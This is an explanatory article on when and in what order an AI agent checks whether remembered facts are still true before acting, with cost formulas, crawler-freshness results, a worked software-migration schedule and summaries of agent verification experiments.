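Some facts can stop a plan altogether. If the agent gives up the plan as soon as one of them proves false, the order of the checks affects how much effort it wastes. Let *p* be the chance that a fact is false and *c* the cost of checking it. For two neighbouring checks, A and B, the expected costs are:

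A first: *c*_A + (1 − *p*_A)*c*_B

B first: *c*_B + (1 − *p*_B)*c*_A

Checking A first takes less effort on average when *p*_A/*c*_A is greater than *p*_B/*c*_B. Swapping the two doesn't affect any other check, because the agent reaches the later ones only if both A and B hold, in either order. An agent can therefore improve any order by swapping neighbours until the facts run from the highest chance of failure per unit of effort to the lowest. This exchange argument assumes that the facts are independent.

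Suppose the practice later wants to move its booking service to the framework's next major version. Any of three facts could rule this out.

| Fact | Chance it is false | Time to check | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host supports the new version | 30% | 5 minutes | 6% |
| The calendar plug-in works with it | 50% | 20 minutes | 2.5% |
| The licence still allows commercial use | 2% | 2 minutes | 1% |

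Checking them in the table's order takes 19.7 minutes on average. Starting with the quickest check takes 20.6 minutes, and starting with the most likely failure takes 23.2.

*Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review, gives this rule and its counterpart for alternatives. If the practice needs only one of several text-message providers to be suitable, the agent should first check the one most likely to be suitable per unit of checking effort. Neither rule accounts for cases where the agent can answer several questions from one release note. Both rules also matter less when a false assumption only requires a repair, because the agent then has to check everything anyway.

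### Checks that cannot change the plan

Besides ordering its checks, an agent has to decide which ones are worth making. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that remembers a delivery address from 60 days ago. As with the commissioner's name, whether to check depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the parcel is valuable and the agent can't confirm the address, it should decline to send the parcel.

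They also show that an agent should sometimes decline without checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, a check costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs $10. The check is worth making only if a lost parcel would cost between about $21 and $810. Below that range, the agent should send the parcel even if the address failed the check. Above it, the agent should decline unless it has a more reliable check, because an address that passes this one still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too great a risk.

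When a plan rests on several doubtful facts, the break-even rule for a single fact can miss checks that are worth making only together. Suppose an agent will act only if it is at least 95% sure of its plan, and the plan rests on two facts that are each 90% likely. Checking only one leaves the agent at most 90% sure, so neither check seems worth making on its own, but checking both could let it act. When Wang and colleagues let their system consider two checks in sequence, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100% in one set of tests, and it allowed no harmful ones.

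### Early checks and late checks

An agent should check a fact early if its choice of plan depends on that fact. If the calendar plug-in doesn't work with the new framework, the agent needs to know before it spends two days rewriting code. If there is a 50% chance that the plug-in won't work and the wasted work would cost $40, checking early saves $20 on average.

An agent should check the facts just before a step it can't undo, because an earlier check can go out of date. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, an agent confirmed an item's specification at step 503, the specification changed at step 641, and the agent failed when it used the old one at step 720.

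Some facts need both checks. If the plug-in's developers publish a release every ten days on average, there is a 26% chance of a new one within three days of the first check. A retention period that changes every 20 years on average has only a 0.04% chance of changing in those three days, so one check is enough. A late check must still come before the last moment when the agent can change course, which Merimi and colleagues call the revision deadline. In their simulated decisions, this deadline fell between half an hour and two hours before the action.

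Agents tend not to check early on whether a remembered constraint still applies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note reported that a targeted discount had driven customers away and prohibited using it again. A newer record had withdrawn that prohibition, and a model that looked up the note's source would see it.

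In the main run, six models looked up that source 20% of the time, compared with 67% when the note didn't include the prohibition. After the prohibition was withdrawn, 77% of decisions still followed it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups for that note, the share fell to 3%. A remembered prohibition can rule out an option before the agent considers it properly, so nothing later in the plan will expose the mistake.

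A real agent wouldn't know which note was out of date, as the experimenter did. But a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action worked about as well in a related test. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note made little difference. With four lookups instead of two, models checked the prohibition 89% of the time without help. The scenario made the prohibited action tempting, so these results don't show how often old prohibitions mislead agents in ordinary work.

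### Branches, open choices and trial runs

A plan with branches needs only the facts on the branch that the agent follows. Suppose an agent has two ways to do a job, and each depends on ten independent facts that are each 98% likely to be true. Each way has an 82% chance of working, and there is a 97% chance that at least one works. If the two ways share five of their ten facts, that second chance falls to 90%. A fallback is therefore most useful when it depends on different facts, and it helps only if the agent discovers the problem while it can still switch.

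An agent can also delay a commitment. It could make the text-message provider a single setting in the booking service, then choose the provider on the last day. This leaves less time for the price to change after the decision. However, the agent has to keep its code compatible with more than one provider.

A trial run tests many assumptions at once, including those nobody listed. If the agent upgrades a copy of the booking service, any function that no longer exists will probably raise an error there, where it does no harm. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions, each 98% likely to be correct, a single trial would confirm all of them about two times in three. If the trial fails because of a single fault, the agent can find the fault in at most five more runs by testing half of the remaining changes each time.

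The agent could also choose which possible cause to check first by weighing how likely each one is against the cost of checking it. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows that when exactly one component is faulty, the lowest-cost order again starts with the component that has the highest chance of failure per unit of testing cost.

A trial on a copy can't reveal changes that don't show up in the copy, such as a new retention period or a price rise. It can also miss a deprecated function, which may still run unless the agent treats warnings as errors.

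### How often to check again

Some facts affect work continuously, so the agent has to decide how often to recheck them. Suppose it is writing code for the calendar plug-in, and each day of work on an outdated release adds $1 of corrections. Let *c* be the cost of a check, ℓ the daily loss while the information is outdated, λ the hazard rate, and *T* the number of days between checks.

Checking costs *c*/*T* per day. A change occurs in a given interval with probability of about λ*T*, and on average it comes halfway through, which leaves the agent with old information for *T*/2 days. The expected loss is therefore about ℓλ*T*/2 per day, and the total daily cost is:

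*c*/*T* + ℓλ*T*/2

The cost is lowest where a slightly longer interval saves as much on checks as it adds in losses, which happens when *c*/*T*² = ℓλ/2. Solving for *T* gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(ℓλ))

With a check cost of 5 cents, a loss of $1 a day, and a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, *T* is √(0.10/0.10), or one day. The agent then spends 5 cents a day on checks and loses another 5 cents a day to outdated information. Checking twice as often or half as often raises the total from 10 cents a day to only 12.5, so a rough estimate of the hazard rate is good enough.

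The approximation works only when a change within one interval is unlikely. The exact interval satisfies 1 − (1 + λ*T*)e^(−λ*T*) = λ*c*/ℓ, which gives 1.03 days in this example. If the information changed 20 times a day, the approximation would give an interval of 1.7 hours. The exact answer would be never to check, because a check would cost as much as the loss it could prevent before the next change.

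The formula also assumes that changes can come at any time and that losses build up steadily. If the provider reviews its prices every 1 January, the agent should check on 2 January. If the whole loss comes from one action, such as signing a contract, the agent should check just before signing.

### A fixed number of checks

An agent with a limited number of checks must divide them among its facts. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), studied the same problem for web crawlers, which revisit pages to keep a search engine's copies current. They wanted to maximise freshness, the average share of copies that match the live pages.

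If a page changes λ times a day and the crawler visits it *f* times a day at regular intervals, its copy is current for a fraction (1 − e^(−*r*))/*r* of the time, where *r* = λ/*f*. Visiting a page as often as it changes keeps the copy current only 63% of the time. To reach 80%, the crawler has to visit a little more than twice as often as the page changes.

Their simplest example has one page that changes nine times a day, another that changes once a day, and a crawler that can make only one visit. Visiting the first page adds about 40 minutes of freshness on average, because the copy will be out of date again within a couple of hours. Visiting the second adds about six hours. They then worked out the best way to divide five visits a day among five pages.

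| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day for the most freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Visits per day for the lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Under the freshness measure, the best schedule never visits the page that changes fastest, because visits to the other pages do more good. By the formula, this schedule keeps 37.4% of the copies current on average, compared with 36.5% for one visit to each page and 31.7% for visits in proportion to the rate of change. Equal visits did better than proportional ones in every case that Cho and Garcia-Molina considered.

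The last row uses a different measure, age, which is how long a copy has been out of date. A copy that is never refreshed keeps getting older, so in this row the fastest-changing page receives slightly more visits than the others. Whether a crawler should give up on fast-changing pages therefore depends on whether a very old copy is worse than one that has just gone out of date.

The freshness result mostly doesn't hold for an agent about to act, because the agent's information has to be right only once, while a crawler's copy has to serve readers at any time until the next visit. The table assumes the agent's information is ten days old and shows how many percentage points a check adds to the chance that it is right when the agent acts.

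| Average time between changes | Acts at once | Acts a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 | 9 |
| 4 days | 92 | 71 |
| 8 hours | 100 | 5 |

If the agent acts at once, checking the fastest-changing fact helps most. If it has to wait a day, checking that fact is nearly useless, and the agent should focus on facts that change more slowly, much as the crawler does. Waiting to check until just before it acts would be better still.

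These calculations need a rate of change for each fact, and past changes are an incomplete guide. Bharti ranked tool servers by how often they had changed. Descriptions had changed before on only 5% of the servers, so rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. About half of the changes were on servers too new to have a history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digital fingerprint changes and checking the whole registry regularly.

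Signals of change can also be unreliable. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the crawler model to handle such signals. An agent could use a library's release feed as a signal of change.

### A four-day migration

Suppose the practice's agent has from Monday to Thursday to move the booking service to the new framework version. At 10 p.m. on Thursday, it will convert the patient database to a format that the old version can't read and delete records whose retention period has ended. The probability that all three facts in the earlier table are true is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.98, or 34%, so the agent should check them before starting. If any is false, it can use the week to install security updates for the old version instead.

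| What the agent checks | When | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Host, plug-in and licence, in that order | Monday morning | Any of them could rule out the upgrade |
| Retention period | Monday | It affects the conversion program and is very unlikely to change by Thursday |
| Framework functions | Tuesday, on a copy with invented patients | One trial run covers many connected changes |
| New plug-in releases | Every morning | The interval formula gives one day |
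| Text-message prices | Thursday afternoon | The agent has left the choice of provider open |
| Plug-in release, host's maintenance notices and backup | Thursday, 9 p.m. | The agent can still call off the conversion |

If the trial run finds one broken function, the agent should read the release notes for the others before it repairs anything, because they have probably changed in the same release. It can also set alerts on the host's notices so that it learns of a power failure between checks. It needs to recheck the host's support for the new version on Thursday only if the host has announced a change.

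Following the schedule takes little time compared with four days of work, but it doesn't remove all the risk. The maintenance notice could appear at 9:30 p.m., and the trial run can't test assumptions about features of the live service that the copy lacks.

### What agent tests have covered

Nobody appears to have tested such a schedule on a real software migration lasting several days. The closest experiments compare ways of choosing which checks to run in simulated worlds.

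Wu and colleagues also tried simpler policies with the same budget. Checking at fixed intervals succeeded 61.4% of the time and checking at random 60.8%, roughly ten points less than weighing the value of each check. A regular schedule is therefore not much use if it ignores which facts matter to the task. The agent that weighed its checks also counted each successful use of a fact in its ordinary work as a check, and saved its budget for facts that the work didn't test.

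*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) uses a simpler rule called EnvProbe. At each step, the agent scores its beliefs and checks the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold and the budget allows it.

Wang and colleagues compared their system, AMV-Guard, with other policies in two simulated environments where some of the agent's memories were out of date. The static version in the table uses the same information but doesn't adapt its choice of checks to earlier results.

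| Environment and policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, never check | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, static version | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, never check | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
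| AppWorld, static version | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, adapting the checks reduced the resources they used by a third without letting any harmful actions through. The count of harmful actions excludes cases where the agent misunderstood the task or planned the wrong action from the start. With those cases included, 7% of runs caused harm. Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, probably because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong results.

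The AppWorld results are less encouraging, because AMV-Guard prevented more than half of the harmful actions but completed fewer tasks than an agent that never checked. The researchers transferred only part of the system to AppWorld, and the differences between AMV-Guard and the static version are small for a sample of 200 runs. Neither environment requires an agent to wait days between a check and an action, so these results are much more useful for deciding which facts to check than when to check them.
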